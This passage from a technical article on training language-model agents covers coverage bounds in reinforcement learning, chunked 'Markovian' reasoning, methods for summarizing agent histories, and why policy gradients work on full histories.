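With H = 10 and a transition model that is wrong once in a thousand predictions, the extra term equals 2, which is too large to be useful for a puzzle worth 1 point. In the experiments, however, prediction errors hardly mattered. The model given all boards and moves scored 58.2 on Sokoban with the true rules and 57.4 with predicted boards.

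### Coverage and the cost of discovery

Yuan and Xie connect their theorem to a result by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, about how much a model's starting abilities limit what it can learn efficiently. The *coverage coefficient* compares the model before training, π_ref, with the best policy π* under a penalty for departing from it:

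C_cov = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

The maximum is over all prompts x and complete answers y. If the original model gives the right proof once in a million attempts and the best policy gives it half the time, C_cov is at least 500,000.

Foster and colleagues consider policies that reweight the original model's answers using a score that is linear in d known features. If d is large enough, any learner that works on all such problems must sometimes draw at least about

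min(C_cov, exp(R/β))

samples, where R is the largest reward and β is the weight of the penalty. The exception is a learner that asks for rewards on a sizable share of all possible answers. C_cov never exceeds exp(R/β), so coverage sets the cost.

In the proof, one hidden answer earns a high reward. The learner can search the possible policy settings for one that favors this answer, which takes a number of samples exponential in d, or it can keep sampling from the original model until the answer turns up. The bound applies to computation rather than to the number of rewards the learner needs to see, and some algorithms need few rewards even when coverage is poor.

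Yuan and Xie see this as evidence that training with histories has a ceiling, which a compact state could avoid. But the bound applies to complete answers, whether or not the text so far is called a state. Foster and colleagues also show that learning from histories can be efficient under a further assumption. Suppose the best policy always writes the right token and the original model writes each one correctly half the time. For an answer of 100 tokens, C_cov is 2¹⁰⁰, but the ratio for any single token is only 2. If the best policy can be written token by token using known features of the text, the computation their algorithm needs depends on the smaller ratio. The algorithm must be able to return to earlier prefixes, which is easy with text. Because prefixes share features, it can apply what it learns after one prefix to others without merging them into a single state.

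### Reasoning in chunks

A model that reasons in text can write its own compact state. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to do this while solving competition mathematics problems. The model writes up to 8,000 tokens, and the software then deletes everything except the question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000. The model then writes up to 4,000 more tokens before the next deletion. Five chunks allow 24,000 tokens of reasoning in total.

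The chunked model was at least as accurate as a model trained with its full reasoning in view and the same total budget. A model limited to 8,000 tokens in total did 5.5% worse, so the chunked model did use its extra length. The chunked model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens when allowed to reason for longer than in training, while the full-context models stopped improving near their training limits.

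Chunks also save computation, because the amount that standard attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with an average of 96,000 reasoning tokens would take 27 months on one H100 processor with the full text and 7 months with chunks. At 24,000 tokens the saving is small, since a training step takes 215 seconds with chunks and 249 seconds with the full text.

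Aghajohari and colleagues point out that full histories have the Markov property, and the method's success doesn't show otherwise. The chunked text is slightly less Markov than the full history because it doesn't include how many chunks remain before a forced stop.

Part of the benefit may also come from the shorter context itself rather than from a better state. The model trained with full text improved by nearly 4% when run in chunks of 8,000 tokens, without further training. The gain disappeared with 16,000 tokens in context. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that short contexts keep the model from stopping too early because it acts as if it had plenty of room left.

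Deleting text hurt performance in several of their tests:

- On 14 × 14 crosswords, two larger models did worse in chunks than with the full text, probably because they lost words they had already found. On 7 × 7 crosswords the results were similar.
- With chunks of only 2,000 tokens, untrained models rarely finished their answers within the budget.
- Qwen3-30B, a model built for long contexts, did better on mathematics and programming when more text carried over, even though the chunks stayed the same size.

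They also expect the method to fail when the answer depends on details scattered through a long document. The last few thousand tokens can't hold all the details that might be needed to answer a later question.

### Work without a known board

Yuan and Xie suggest compact states for practical work, such as the current code and test logs for programming, or the set of proved lemmas for mathematics. These are reasonable starting points but can leave out important information. A failed attempt to prove a lemma adds nothing to the set of proved lemmas, so an agent that sees only this set might try the same approach again. Similarly, the current code doesn't contain a request that a user made only in conversation.

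When nobody knows the right state, developers can train a model to write summaries, but they have to decide what makes a summary good. Yuan and Xie note that compression alone doesn't make a state Markov, and current training goals reward different things.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, hide random parts of an agent's history and reward the summarizer when another model can reconstruct them from the summary. They also penalize long summaries. This training needs no information about the task, but in the corridor it would reward remembering the useless lamp colors. The summaries cut estimated costs by about 78% on a search benchmark and 75% on a programming benchmark, while performance fell by 0.04 in absolute terms on each.

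*CoMem* (2026) instead rewards a summary if it leads the agent to the same action as the full history would. The summary can therefore leave out irrelevant lamps, but the method also copies the agent's mistakes. If the agent ignores the signal in the corridor even when it has the full history, the summarizer gets no extra reward for keeping that signal.

*CompactionRL* (2026) makes summarizing part of the agent's training task. Using a different model to write the summaries, with the same model still doing the task, changed the results substantially.

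*FOCUS* (2026) keeps original passages instead of writing summaries. It uses a draft model to generate plans and keeps the passages that those plans repeatedly cite. It then restores other passages whose loss might cause repeated mistakes.

A shorter context can also improve an agent's decisions. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), replacing the transcript with periodic summaries helped a language model explore more widely. The paper suggests that a long transcript may lead the model to settle too early on a poor solution. But in one task, a tree search, the summary still listed every past query, along with the best result so far and the places left to try. The improvement there may therefore come as much from better organization as from discarding information.

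Another option is to show the agent its full history as a compressed image. Feng and colleagues found that this retained over 95% of the performance of text-based agents with less than half the tokens. They also trained the agent to choose how much to compress, giving it a bonus for compression only when the agent completed the task.

### Why training on full histories works at all

Language models do learn from full histories, even though the histories almost never repeat. One reason is that the basic method of training them doesn't require repetition. A *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change a model's weights to increase its average reward fastest. The probability of a whole run is the product of the environment's probabilities ρ(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) and the model's probabilities π(aₜ | hₜ). Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend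 on the weights, so they drop out of the derivative. What remains is

gradient = E[R · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)]

R is the total reward of the run, the sum is over the run's steps, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights. A developer can estimate this average from sample runs without knowing ρ. The formula holds whether the model's input is the full history, a summary or the end of a chunk. Aghajohari and colleagues derive their training method from it. Yang and colleagues note that the estimate is right on average but varies a lot from sample to sample.

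Learning can be impractical even with a correct gradient. If a policy has separate weights for each of the 2,048 histories at the corridor's fork, a successful turn changes the policy's choice after only one of them. Suppose instead the policy has a single weight w and obeys the signal with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). At w = 0 it obeys half the time. With a learning rate of 1, one successful walk raises w to 0.5, and the policy then obeys the signal 62% of the time after every history.

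A neural network lies between these extremes. Each update changes weights that the network uses for all histories, so what it learns from one history affects its behavior after others. Pretraining has already taught it to recognize many useful similarities, such as when two differently worded reports describe the same error. In effect, the network applies an implicit, approximate state map. This map can change with every update, and no theorem guarantees that it groups the right histories together.

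Yuan and Xie tested which parts of the input their full-history models used. Removing the current board reduced the scores to almost zero, so the models depended on it heavily. Keeping only the current board also reduced the Sokoban score, from 58.2 to 3.1. Either the models also used the earlier history, or the unfamiliar input format hurt their performance. In another test, on Sudoku with the smaller model, the full-history version caught up with the current-board version when it was trained on more examples before GRPO. This suggests that, with enough training, a model can learn to ignore the unnecessary part of its history.

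A developer can partly check how a model implicitly maps histories to states by giving it two histories that lead to the same board and comparing its probabilities for each next move. A large difference shows that the model treats equivalent situations differently, while close agreement is evidence only about the histories tested.
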